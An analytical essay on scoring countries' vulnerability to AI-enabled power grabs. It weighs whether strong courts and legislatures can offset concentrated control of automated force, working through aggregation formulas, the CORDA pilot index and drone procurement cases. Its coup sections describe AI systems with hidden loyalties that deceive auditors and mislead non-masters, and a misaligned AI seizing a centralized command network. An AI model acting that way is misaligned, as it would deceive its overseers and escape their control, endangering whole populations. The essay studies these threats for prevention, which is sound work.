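# Whether strong institutions can offset concentrated AI control in a country's vulnerability score

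## How a country index lets one strength offset another

An AI-enabled power seizure occurs when a small group uses advanced AI to take illegitimate control of a state. The group may stage a coup, or it may already hold office and dismantle the checks on its power. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes both forms. In the first, a military leader or a hostile foreign government makes a country's military AI loyal to them. In the second, political leaders, who may well have been elected, use AI-assisted surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition.

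AI mainly changes how much a ruler needs other people. As the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, dictators have always depended on police officers, censors, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats, any of whom may shirk, leak or conspire. Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that AI could let an autocrat watch these subordinates far more closely or replace them. Replacement matters most in the use of violence. Automated force means weapons, robots and command systems that can coerce people without soldiers or police carrying out the order.

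Someone who wants to seize a state needs only a decisive share of its force, meaning enough to succeed if the rest does not intervene. A country's vulnerability therefore depends a good deal on how many independent people or bodies must agree before a decisive share of automated force can act. That number, converted to a score, is the dispersal of control. Its opposite, AI centralization, is highest when a single office can activate a decisive share without anyone else's agreement.

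Estimates of the danger are still personal judgments. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. It rests on what nonplus calls gut estimates, some of them fed through a simple model. The breakdown by route is more useful than the total. A route is one distinct way a seizure could happen, with its own conditions that must all hold. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while routes that involve only the leader of an AI company come to about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's own government would probably notice the firm's growing power and is strong enough to step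 in.

If that is roughly right, it matters a great deal which country the would-be usurper lives in, which is the basic reason for scoring countries. However, no score for a democracy's domestic checks would capture one of the two largest routes on nonplus's list, an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Assessments of AI risk usually look at models and the companies that make them, rather than at countries. Snell, Mohamed and colleagues cite this gap in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* as a motive for their pilot index of a related danger. Measures of democracy do cover countries, and nearly a quarter of the world's nations were backsliding in 2025, according to *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*, the University of Gothenburg's summary of the latest report from its V-Dem Institute. But a measure of how democratic a country is now does not show how easily someone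 who controlled its drones could end its democracy.

### From raw data to a total

A composite indicator is a score that combines several measurements. Statisticians have a fairly settled procedure for building one, and the standard handbook, which Nardo, Saisana and colleagues wrote for the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives technical guidelines.

The builder of an index first chooses its components, the features that are scored separately and then combined. A simple vulnerability index might have three. The first is institutional constraint, the power of courts, legislatures, officials and officers to stop an executive or faction from acting unlawfully. The second is civic and media resilience, the capacity of the press, associations and the public to notice an attempted seizure of power and resist it. The third is how widely control over automated force is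 dispersed. Other builders would choose different components. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) concludes that the automation of labor, with the inequality it may bring, threatens democracies most, and that military automation plays only a contributing role. An index based on this conclusion would need a component for the labor market.

Each component then needs raw indicators, and these come in awkward units. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. Dispersal of control might start as a count of bodies. To put such things on a common footing, many builders use min-max normalization:

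score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose a single body can launch a decisive share of automated force in the least dispersed country, while six bodies must agree to do so in the most dispersed country. A country that requires three bodies to agree scores 100 × (3 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1), or 40. If a higher raw value means more danger, the index's builder reverses the scale so that 100 is always the safest score.

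The builder next averages the indicators within each component to get a component score from 0 to 100, then combines the component scores into a total using a formula called the aggregation rule. Offsetting can happen before that last step, since an independent supreme court can make up for a compliant legislature within a single score for institutional constraint. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises builders to consider how far up to aggregate, and whether a surplus in one indicator should be able to make up for a deficit in another.

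An aggregation rule is compensatory if a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Non-compensatory rules don't allow this, and partly compensatory rules allow it but require increasingly large gains elsewhere for each further loss. Munda and Nardo (2005) give the standard example of the problem in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*. In an additive index of the environment, clean air can compensate for a loss of drinking water, a trade few people would accept. Yet Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo (2011) note in *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* that the weighted arithmetic average remains by far the most common rule. In *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-Compensatory Composite Indicators*, Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues point to an inventory of more than 400 composite indicators and remark that the field has kept using this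 average despite years of criticism.

### Three invented countries

With three components of equal weight, the arithmetic mean is their sum divided by three, and the geometric mean is the cube root of their product. The minimum is the lowest of the three, and an index that uses it follows a weakest-link rule, under which a country is as safe as its worst component.

The three countries in this example are hypothetical. Country A has excellent courts and a vigorous press, but a very small group controls its automated force. Country B is middling at everything. Country C has weak institutions and an intimidated press, but many separate bodies control its automated force.

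| Country | Institutional constraint | Civic and media resilience | Dispersal of control | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 10 | 65 | 44.1 | 10 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 85 | 50 | 44.7 | 30 |

Under the arithmetic mean, A ties with B for first place, 15 points ahead of C. Under either of the other rules, A comes last, even though the facts about its judges, newspapers and drones are the same. The choice of rule also changes rankings in real data. In the pilot index by Snell and colleagues, New Zealand drops from 10th of 27 countries to 19th when the geometric mean replaces the arithmetic mean.

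The arithmetic mean penalizes centralized control less than it may appear to. If A's dispersal score fell from 10 to 0, giving it the most centralized control of any country in the index, its total would fall only to 61.7, still well ahead of C. Each lost point of dispersal lowers the total by a third of a point, even when the dispersal score is already near zero.

The geometric mean falls much further than the arithmetic mean when one score is very low. *Aggregation and weighting*, a guide from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), holds one indicator at 50 and varies another from 1 to 100. When the second indicator is 1, the arithmetic mean is 25.5 and the geometric mean is about 7. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, which is a practical problem because min-max normalization gives the worst country on each indicator a zero. UNHCR's example avoids this by starting the scale at 1. The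 geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all the scores are equal, as B's are.

The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean affects how far a strength can offset a weakness. In *Aggregation methods*, a set of training slides for the Joint Research Centre, Caperna (2023) illustrates this with three options scored on safety and yumminess. One gets 9 for safety and 2 for yumminess, one gets 1 and 10, and one gets 5 and 5. By the arithmetic mean, the delicious but very unsafe option scores 5.5 and beats the balanced one, which scores 5. By the geometric mean, the unsafe option scores 3.2 and comes last.

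The order of A and C under the geometric mean means little, because the gap is only 0.6 of a point. If A's dispersal score were 11 instead of 10, its geometric mean would be 45.5 and it would pass C. No one can measure control over automated force to within one point in a hundred, so the two countries are best read as tied, well below B. The minimum separates them more clearly, but it ignores every component except the lowest. A country with 10 on all three components would get the same score as A, despite A's stronger courts and newspapers.

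Index builders who want to avoid both extremes can use a threshold rule, which caps or fixes the overall score once a country crosses a set level on one component. Penalties and power means give finer control over how much one component can offset another.

### What a weight really is

Munda and Nardo show that the weights in an additive index set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, not how important each component is. Most people read weights as importance, and in 2003 the OECD itself advised giving greater weight to the more significant components. Giving dispersal more weight in an arithmetic mean would increase the institutional strength needed to offset concentrated control, but it would still allow the offset.

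Their argument starts from a question about compensation. Take a country that loses one point on component j. How many points must it gain on component r to keep the same total? In an additive index the loss lowers the total by the weight of j, and each point gained on r raises it by the weight of r. The two cancel when

points of r needed = weight of j ÷ weight of r

This formula doesn't include the countries' scores, so with equal weights, one point of dispersal counts as much as one point of institutional constraint in A, B and C, no matter how much dispersal each country has.

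For other aggregation rules Munda and Nardo give a general version: divide the rate at which the total changes with j by the rate at which it changes with r. Applied to the geometric mean, this yields

points of r needed = (weight of j ÷ weight of r) × (score on r ÷ score on j)

Here the rate depends on the country's scores. For A, with equal weights, it is 95 ÷ 10, so one point of dispersal is worth 9.5 points of institutional constraint. For B it is 1. For C it is 30 ÷ 85, or about 0.35, because C scores high on dispersal and low on institutional constraint. The figure of 9.5 is exact only for very small changes. If A's dispersal score fell from 10 to 9, its institutional score would have to rise to 105.6 to make up the loss, but the scale stops at 100, so stronger institutions alone could not fully compensate.

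The builder could keep the arithmetic mean but raise the weight on dispersal. If dispersal gets half of the total weight and the other two components a quarter each, A drops to 51.3 and comes last, behind C at 58.8 and B at 65. But the new rate, two points of institutions for one of dispersal, applies to every country, so it cannot be high for A and low for countries like C that already score well on dispersal. To reproduce A's rate of 9.5, the builder would have to put about 83% of the weight on dispersal. C would then lead the table with 75.9, despite its weak courts and cowed press, and the index would measure little besides dispersal.

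Exchange rates also depend on how the builder measured things. In the earlier example, the number of bodies that must agree ran from one to six, so each extra body was worth 20 points. If the index added a single country that requires eleven, each extra body would be worth 10. An additional veto over the drones would then add half as many points of institutional constraint, even though the weights were still equal. Munda and Nardo make the same point with a sustainability index in which the weight on GDP has to change when the builder switches from national GDP to GDP per head. They argue that the importance of a thing should not depend on the units used to measure it.

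Their remedy is to use a different family of rules, which compare countries in pairs and treat each component as a weighted vote. Under these rules, a component's weight does reflect its importance. Caperna describes one such rule, the Copeland score, which is a country's wins minus its defeats, and calls the approach fully non-compensatory. In our example, A beats B on institutions and civic resilience and loses on dispersal, so A wins two votes to one. A beats C the same way. A therefore comes first outright, a better result than it got from the arithmetic mean. The score takes into account that A is behind on dispersal but not how far behind, which is what someone worried about a coup would most want to know. A rule can therefore be called non-compensatory and still fail to protect against offsetting. To restrict offsetting, a power-seizure index would need a rule under which the depth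 of a shortfall counts.

The choice of rule also affects what a government does to improve its score. Caperna gives the example of a country that scores 10 out of 10 for food, 8.6 for drink and 1.4 for sanitation. A one-point gain in either drink or sanitation raises its arithmetic mean from 6.7 to 7, but the gain in drink raises its geometric mean by 4% and the gain in sanitation raises it by 20%. Similarly, if A's government raises its institutions score from 95 to 100 or its dispersal score from 10 to 15, its arithmetic mean rises to 66.7. Its geometric mean rises from 44.1 to 44.8 with the gain in institutions and to 50.4 with the gain in dispersal. Under the arithmetic mean, a government that preferred to keep its drones under one command could raise its score just as much by improving its judiciary.

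Whether A deserves that reward depends on what would happen if someone there tried to take over. If very few people control a country's automated force, should excellent courts, legislatures and newspapers be able to make up for that in its vulnerability score?

There are four main views on whether strong institutions should offset concentrated AI control in the total score. Some hold that they should, because strong institutions decide who gets to control AI and can stop whoever abuses it. Others reply that control of automated force decides the outcome, since a court order can do little against a faction that needs no one's obedience, and that a low score on dispersal should therefore limit the total. A third view is that the protection institutions give depends on who controls AI, and vice versa, so no fixed trade-off between the two scores can be right. The fourth is to drop the total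 and publish the component scores separately, so that readers see both A's 95 and its 10.

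## The case that strong institutions do offset concentrated AI

People who would give courts and legislatures full weight in the score point to the decisions that come long before anyone could turn automated force on their own country. Someone has to request the money, write the contract, choose the office that can activate the system and decide who may inspect it. Strong institutions give other people a say in each of those decisions. On this view, two countries with identical drones and AI models can face very different risks, because in one of them a would-be usurper must get past a budget committee, a court and an auditor before reaching the controls.

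Suppose, for illustration, that three bodies each get one chance to block a plan that would put a decisive share of force under a single office. If each body misses the danger one time in five, the plan goes through 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each misses it seven times in ten, the plan goes through 34% of the time. The technology is the same in both cases, but the plan is about 43 times less likely to go through with the better institutions. This calculation assumes that the three bodies err independently, which is optimistic in a country where one party runs all of them.

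### Control at the point of purchase

Germany offers a recent example of this early control. The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, must approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million. In February 2026 the Defence Ministry asked it for thousands of loitering munitions, drones that hover over a target until an operator orders an attack. Connor and Shelton (2026) reported in DW's *Germany news* that the committee agreed but held the overall programme well below what the ministry wanted. The first order was for 4,300 drones from Helsing and 2,200 from Stark Defence, at about €270 million per company, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*.

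The committee capped the programme, including the first order, at €1 billion per company. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, the ministry had set ceilings of €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, so the cap cut Stark's potential business by about two thirds. The committee also required the ministry to report on future spending. Members wanted to know who was backing the weapons makers, and a week before the vote Table.Media's *Armaments* (2026) reported that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, would brief them on the influence of Peter Thiel, an American investor who owns a stake in Stark.

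Großwald, a defence news service, describes the result as control by instalment, in which the ministry gets its drones quickly and parliament keeps a veto over how many. It reports that the ministry must return to parliament for each new batch, but according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026), the ministry must return only if it wants to exceed the cap. The difference is large because, at the prices of the first order, the €2 billion allowed under the two caps would buy roughly 24,000 drones, compared with the 6,500 already approved.

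This is real institutional power, exercised before the weapons exist. But a dispersal score measures which office can activate the drones and how many people must agree first, and the reported conditions cover only money, quantity and disclosure. These drones also still need an operator to order each attack, and they are going to a brigade in Lithuania, so the committee was not ruling on a domestic force that could act without soldiers.

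The committee also seldom refuses a purchase. In September it approved every defence purchase put before it, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Approves All Twelve 25-Million Submissions* (2026). Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026) reports that it cleared six more in November, including weapons for Heron TP drones, while a planned purchase of Spike-ER2 missiles dropped off the list. A high approval rate could mean that the committee approves purchases with little scrutiny, or that the ministry only submits what it expects to pass. The February cap fits the second explanation better, though a single cap is weak evidence.

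Courts can act early too. The AI company Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed any lawful use, and in March 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars the department and its contractors from using the company's products, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In August, federal judge Rita Lin held that the government had acted illegally. She wrote that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its own model, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

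Defenders of offsetting can fairly cite this case. A court protected a supplier that had refused to help build weapons that fire without a human decision, and when suppliers can safely refuse, the executive needs the agreement of one more party. However, Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*, a report on a temporary order in the dispute, notes that the Pentagon remained free to hire other contractors, so it can buy autonomous weapons elsewhere even if the company wins the whole dispute. The August ruling also may not be final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected an appeal, and a second designation was still before another court.

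The American dispute also complicates the idea that procurement is a safeguard, because the buyer pressed for looser limits. A procurement office belongs to the executive and restrains it only if the office answers to someone outside the executive, as the German ministry answers to the budget committee. An index that gave credit for an elaborate purchasing bureaucracy without considering who could overrule it would measure procedure rather than restraint on the executive.

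Institutions can still set rules for how an AI system is used after it is deployed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and steps to give several actors the power to prevent a coup. A country with a working legislature and independent auditors is better placed to write such rules and check that AI systems follow them.

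AI may help people who oversee government. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes Rosie, a program that activists launched in Brazil in 2016 to search the expense claims of members of parliament and publish the suspicious ones. The same method could in principle be used on defence contracts. But Page adds the condition that AI must serve individual citizens, and that the companies that make it must have little central influence over the information citizens get from it. Better oversight therefore depends on control of AI already being fairly dispersed.

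### The CORDA pilot

At least one index already builds offsetting into its arithmetic. Snell, Mohamed, Hung and Wypyski's pilot for CORDA, a student group concerned with AI and democracy, scores 27 countries on their vulnerability to AI-amplified democratic backsliding. That danger overlaps with the slower kind of power seizure, the dismantling of checks from within. The index has five components, which its makers call drivers:

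- **Economic inequality.** AI replaces workers, and a government that lives off AI revenue instead of broad income taxes has less reason to heed its citizens, much as some oil states do.
- **Information environment.** Synthetic content and finely targeted propaganda make it harder to know what is true.
- **Elite defection.** Winner-take-all profits break up the usual balance among powerful groups.
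- **State capacity.** AI develops faster than governments can regulate it, and technology firms exploit the gaps between jurisdictions.
- **Polarization.** Social media algorithms amplify outrage and isolate people with those who agree with them.

The five drivers draw on 117 indicators, 29 about AI and 88 about the general health of democracy. The group chose countries for geographical and political variety, used min-max normalization, and applied a 30% limit on missing data. A country's total is the simple mean of its five driver scores. Denmark ranks first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6.

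All of the top ten are liberal democracies, and the group suggests that their resilient institutions plausibly buffer them against AI's effects. The ranking cannot confirm this because three quarters of the indicators measure how healthy a democracy is. Healthy democracies would probably score well even if their institutions did nothing to blunt AI's effects. Detecting a buffer would require comparing later outcomes in countries with similar AI but different institutions.

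Polarization is the lowest score for every country in the top two thirds of the table, but for almost none in the bottom third. This is partly because countries differ least on polarization, where scores span 32.3 points, compared with roughly 60 for the other drivers. Economic inequality and weak state capacity lower the scores of the bottom third the most. The polarization indicators also correlate poorly with one another, and the group suspects that they reflect influences that belong to other drivers.

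The group says it uses the simple mean because it is simple and rewards overall strength. It concedes that this assumes strong drivers can compensate for weak ones. It thinks there is also a good case for rewarding balance instead, and it is still grappling with the choice.

The group includes so many general democracy indicators because it wants authoritarian states to score worse than democracies at any given level of AI capability. The idea came from a conversation with a colleague, Jeba Sania, about unpublished case studies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In those cases, the level of AI at which risks to democracy appeared varied with the type of regime. Authoritarian governments already tend to concentrate power, so even modest AI was dangerous in their hands when it would not have been in a democracy.

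A simple mean captures only part of this attractive version of the offsetting view. If a country's total is the mean of its institutions and AI safety scores, a democracy with 90 on institutions and 80 on AI safety scores 85, while an autocracy with 30 and 80 scores 55. If AI developments then cut both countries' AI safety scores to 40, the democracy falls to 65 and the autocracy to 35. The autocracy ranks lower throughout, as the group intended, but both countries lose 20 points, whereas Sania's cases suggest that the same technology would not damage them equally.

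The group also tested other ways of filling in missing data, normalizing the indicators and weighting them, and its rankings barely changed. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean had a larger effect. New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th because of its relatively weak polarization score.

A country can drop nine places without a large change in its score. A country with 85 on four drivers and 35 on the fifth has an arithmetic mean of 75 and a geometric mean of 71.2, while a country with 75 on all five has a mean of 75 by either method. Where many countries have similar scores, a difference of four points can move a country down many places. Still, the test shows that the pilot's rankings are robust to almost every choice except the one in dispute. New Zealand's fall came from polarization, so it isn't evidence about drones.

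The pilot has no score for control of automated force. It defines its state capacity driver around regulators who cannot keep up with technology firms, which leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch. The group acknowledges this gap and cites work arguing that AI could remove the bureaucratic checks on which democracy relies, particularly if the head of state controls the systems in practice. It considers these scenarios hard to measure because they depend on strong assumptions about how a government deploys AI, but it wants to work on them. *CORDA Democracy Preservation Fellowship open until Monday, 30.03*, an announcement of its eight-week programme for young researchers, lists preventing AI-enabled coups among the topics.

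Filling the gap with one more driver would not change much if the index kept its simple mean. If a sixth driver measured dispersal of control and had the same weight as the others, a zero on it would lower Denmark's total from 86.2 to 71.8, and a perfect 100 would raise China's from 28.6 to 40.5. These sixth-driver scores are invented, but even this largest possible difference in control over automated force would leave Denmark 31 points ahead.

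The treatment of missing data would matter more. The pilot leaves unavailable indicators out of a country's average without penalty. This is reasonable for unemployment figures, but for military command arrangements it could reward secrecy. If Country A (95 on institutions, 90 on civic resilience, 10 on dispersal) concealed who controls its drones, its arithmetic mean would rise from 65 to 92.5. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces the AI Pluralism Index, which rates AI developers and handles this problem better. Where evidence is missing, the index gives two scores, one counting only what the evidence confirms and the other leaving the unknown items out. Country A would get 61.7 by the first method.

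### What speaks for simply adding

Even someone who doubts that courts can stop drones might prefer an additive index, for practical reasons.

An additive score is easy to break into its parts. Country A's total of 65 consists of 31.7 points from institutions, 30 from civic resilience and 3.3 from dispersal, so readers can see that dispersal is its weakness. The CORDA group regards indices primarily as tools for raising awareness, and a formula people can follow is valuable for that purpose. The geometric mean has no such simple breakdown, because each component's effect depends on all the others.

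Additive scores also vary less when the data are poor, as data on military AI will be. If A's true dispersal score could be anything from 5 to 15, its arithmetic mean would be between 63.3 and 66.7, while its geometric mean would be between 35 and 50.4. With a geometric mean, a country's rank might therefore depend on one analyst's guess about a classified chain of command.

With an arithmetic mean, every improvement also raises the score. If Country C, with its weak courts and intimidated press, raised its civic resilience from 35 to 55, its mean would go from 50 to 56.7. Under a weakest-link rule, its overall score would stay at 30 because its institutions would still score 30. A government whose reforms leave its score unchanged for years may start to ignore the index.

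These are good reasons to publish an arithmetic mean, but weaker reasons to make it the headline score. The mean is steady because of the same insensitivity that worries critics. It hardly moves when A's dispersal falls to zero, which is when readers would most want a warning. Because it rewards every improvement equally, it also lets a government raise its score by improving its courts while leaving its drones under one command.

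### Double credit

The argument from timing also creates a double-counting problem for its proponents. If institutions protect a country mainly by preventing anyone from centralizing automated force, their success already shows up in the dispersal score. A country whose legislature insists on six separate commands scores high for dispersal, then scores high again on the same index for having such a legislature.

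In Country A, this protection failed or nobody attempted it. A scores 95 on institutional constraint, but a very small group controls its automated force. If the 95 offsets the 10, A's institutions get credit for preventing something that has already happened.

Kaufman (2024), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, distinguishes between the factors that insulate a democracy from backsliding and those that help it resist an illiberal leader already in power. The same court may be good at one and poor at the other. Once control over force is centralized, a vulnerability index should give institutions credit only for their ability to resist such a leader.

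How much credit that is can be put as a number. Let k be the share of a country's institutional strength that still works after someone has centralized automated force, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the other two components keep their full weight, the total becomes

total = (k × institutional constraint + civic resilience + dispersal) ÷ (k + 2)

Applied to the three invented countries, including B, which scores 65 on everything, this gives:

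| Share of institutional strength that still works | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (k = 1) | 65 | 65 | 50 |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 59 | 65 | 54 |
| None (k = 0) | 50 | 65 | 60 |

A ties with B only if its institutions lose nothing when force is centralized. A and C swap ranks at a k of about 0.31, so anyone who thinks A is safer than C must believe that roughly a third or more of A's institutional strength would survive the centralization of its drones. Nobody has measured k, and it surely varies between countries, but the formula applies one value to all of them. The formula also gives the press and civic groups full credit, even though some of their protection also comes from preventing centralization.

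Defenders can reply that A's parliament may have approved a single command deliberately, perhaps to respond faster to a foreign attack, and kept the power to reverse its decision. A low dispersal score would then reflect a choice rather than a failure, and the main question would be whether parliament could still undo it. The German caps show how a legislature can keep some of this power, though they only limit how much the army can buy and do not take back drones it already has.

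Institutions also guard routes that involve no drones. An elected leader who wants to pack the courts or postpone an election has to beat judges and legislators directly, and strong institutions deserve full credit for resisting. This is a good reason to keep institutional constraint in the index, but it doesn't show that the credit should carry over to a route on which a faction already commands a decisive share of force.

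Defenders can also point out that coups are rare in established democracies and that soldiers have sometimes refused to carry them out, though this record comes from human armies.

Another objection to this view is that weapons can outlast the political conditions under which a parliament approved them. Of the ten countries that V-Dem newly classed as autocratizing in its 2026 report, six are in Europe and North America, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the University of Gothenburg. A legislature may approve a centralized drone command because it trusts strong courts to supervise it, but the courts may be much weaker by the time the drones arrive. In an interview with ECPS, Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, also argues that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation that moves at machine speed. A committee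 that meets every few weeks can cap a contract, but it may never get to vote on a software update that changes whose orders the drones accept.

The case for offsetting is therefore strongest before centralization, when institutions can still refuse the money or divide the command. Afterwards, a court can declare the faction's orders void and a legislature can cut off its funds, but k depends on who would enforce those decisions against the people who control the drones.

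## The case that control of automated force decides the outcome

Courts and legislatures command few armed people. When a judge rules an order unlawful, the ruling takes effect because officers, police and civil servants obey it. Some argue that a very low score for dispersal of control should cap the total score because advanced AI could make these people's cooperation unnecessary.

Davidson and colleagues make this argument most fully. They start with rulers' dependence on subordinates, which Gunitsky also describes. They add that rulers have needed ordinary workers too, and that this has spread power through society. They consider AI that would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described such AI as far beyond existing systems, though many researchers and industry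 leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

### Three risk factors

The simplest danger is singular loyalty, meaning an AI workforce that openly obeys one person or a small group. This danger can arise even if nobody is planning a coup when the government buys the machines. In one of the report's scenarios, a military hurries to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

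A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. Once AI systems have replaced the company's engineers, the executive could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to the systems they design, which may eventually include weapons. In 2025 researchers could already train models to hide their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. It may become harder to discover if later auditors have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

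The remaining factor is exclusive access, in which a few people have far better AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy than anyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a government might merge those that are left into one project. Executives within a project could also use dangerous models themselves while withholding them from staff. Even a short lead might be enough to create this gap. The report cites Davidson's forecast of a 40% chance that the first four months after AI takes over AI research will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates.

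Each factor makes the others easier to bring about. Openly loyal systems inside a company can insert secret loyalties into its products. A head of state with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser can ask how to get loyal systems into the army and whether the systems already there would support a coup. A secretly loyal system can work at full strength for its master while giving everyone else poor or misleading advice. An index that scored the three factors separately and averaged them would miss these interactions.

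Davidson and colleagues say that established democracies are exposed too, even though coups are rare there. They attribute that record to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to do the same. Replacing soldiers with robots could remove both that loyalty and that expectation. Democratic leaders may even have a respectable reason to ask for robots that obey them, since the head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces.

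Automating force affects the institutional constraint score as well as the dispersal score. Institutional constraint includes officers' power to stop unlawful action, so part of Country A's 95 may reflect officers who would refuse to join a coup. If A replaces those officers with software, that part of the score is out of date, and the index should lower it before anyone considers whether strong institutions offset concentrated AI control.

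### How orders pass down a command network

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains that a commander's authority becomes control over force only because people at every level pass orders on and carry them out. A top commander might order the capture of an island. Subordinates break this into smaller orders, until someone is steering a ship to a set of coordinates and someone else is firing at a particular target. Armies lose this dependence on people's cooperation when they replace them.

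The people in an army must mostly obey orders, or the army would break into parts working against one another. But they keep a little independence, which Torges calls a safety valve. A soldier can question an order that doesn't fit what the unit sees, carry out a reckless order slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. So the people below don't automatically carry out a corrupt order from the top.

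Automation removes this safeguard from the bottom of the network upwards. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement, which the US Air Force is pursuing with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, one crewed plane directs several drones. The drones replace human pilots who could have hesitated. At the next stage, a lead drone receives a broad instruction, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and assigns the individual manoeuvres, replacing the human who used to coordinate them. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop militaries from repeating this at every level until one person commands a network that reliably does whatever that person wants.

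Such a network has a single point of failure. An outside hacker, a disloyal insider or a misaligned AI system (one pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) could take over the whole force by compromising the top of the network. An index of power seizure by people would not cover a misaligned system acting for itself. The risk rises well before automation is complete. Torges says it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, a number that falls by default with every human removed from the chain. Designers can resist this default, for example by borrowing safeguards from nuclear forces.

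Military competition pushes governments to automate their forces. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Lacey expects that artificial general intelligence could make war too fast for human thought, and argues that any country that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose. This prediction applies mainly to the decisive early battles of a war, and it gives a government little reason to automate the garrison in its own capital. A legislature could let the army automate its front line and still require human soldiers at home, although the government could also use drones bought for the front at home.

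### Counting the people who must agree

Torges's idea matches the count behind the dispersal score. Call that count N, the smallest number of independent people who can together set a decisive share of force in motion. An analyst could find it in three steps:

1. List the country's armed units and estimate each one's share of its total force.
2. For each unit, list the people whose agreement it needs before it can act.
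3. Find the group of units that makes up a decisive share with the fewest people, counting anyone who controls several units only once.

In a hypothetical army of ten equal units, any three can seize the state if the rest do nothing. A unit of soldiers acts only if its commander and 200 troops agree, so N, the number of people who must agree to the seizure, is 3 × 201, or 603. If robots that obey the unit commander replace the soldiers in three units, N falls to 3. If one officer then takes over all three units, N falls to 1, although seven of the ten units are still human. Automating those seven would leave N at 1. The percentage of an army that is automated is therefore a poor substitute for N.

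The people counted in N have to be independent. If a drone command needs a second person's approval but a minister can replace that person with a friend, the second person adds nothing to N. They also need enough time and information to refuse. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes targeting decisions that reportedly took as little as 20 seconds, in which the human role had shrunk to confirming that the person identified was male.

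The pace of targeting is still increasing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or one every 86 seconds. According to the Maven programme, it has since reached 5,000 in a day, or one every 17 seconds. Many officers can share the work of checking, so these figures don't show how long anyone spent on a target. An analyst who finds a documented human approval step should still ask how often the approver has rejected a target.

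Legal rules may not set the number, N, either. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* quotes the US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". N could still be 1 under that standard, because one commander exercising sound judgment over a thousand drones could meet it.

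Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and official documents would reveal only one of them, a flawed command structure. Every system in the chain of command might be secretly loyal to a developer outside it. A hacker could seize six separate commands at once if they all ran software with the same flaw. Someone might also build a robot force in secret, and the analyst's list of units would omit it. An N taken from documents is therefore an upper limit on the true number.

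### Why the count suggests a threshold

A simple model shows why someone might want a threshold here and not merely a larger weight. Suppose that the would-be usurper is one of the N people and has to win over the others, each of whom independently agrees with probability p. Then

chance that everyone agrees = p^(N − 1)

Strong institutions lower p, because potential accomplices expect a court to punish plotters and protect those who refuse. The table uses invented values of p, 10% where institutions are strong and 60% where they are weak.

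| People who must agree (N) | Chance with strong institutions | Chance with weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.001% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 1% | 36% |
| 2 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Good institutions cut the chance by a factor of six when two people must agree, and by far more when six must agree. When one person is enough, the exponent is zero and p drops out of the formula, because there is no accomplice for a court to deter.

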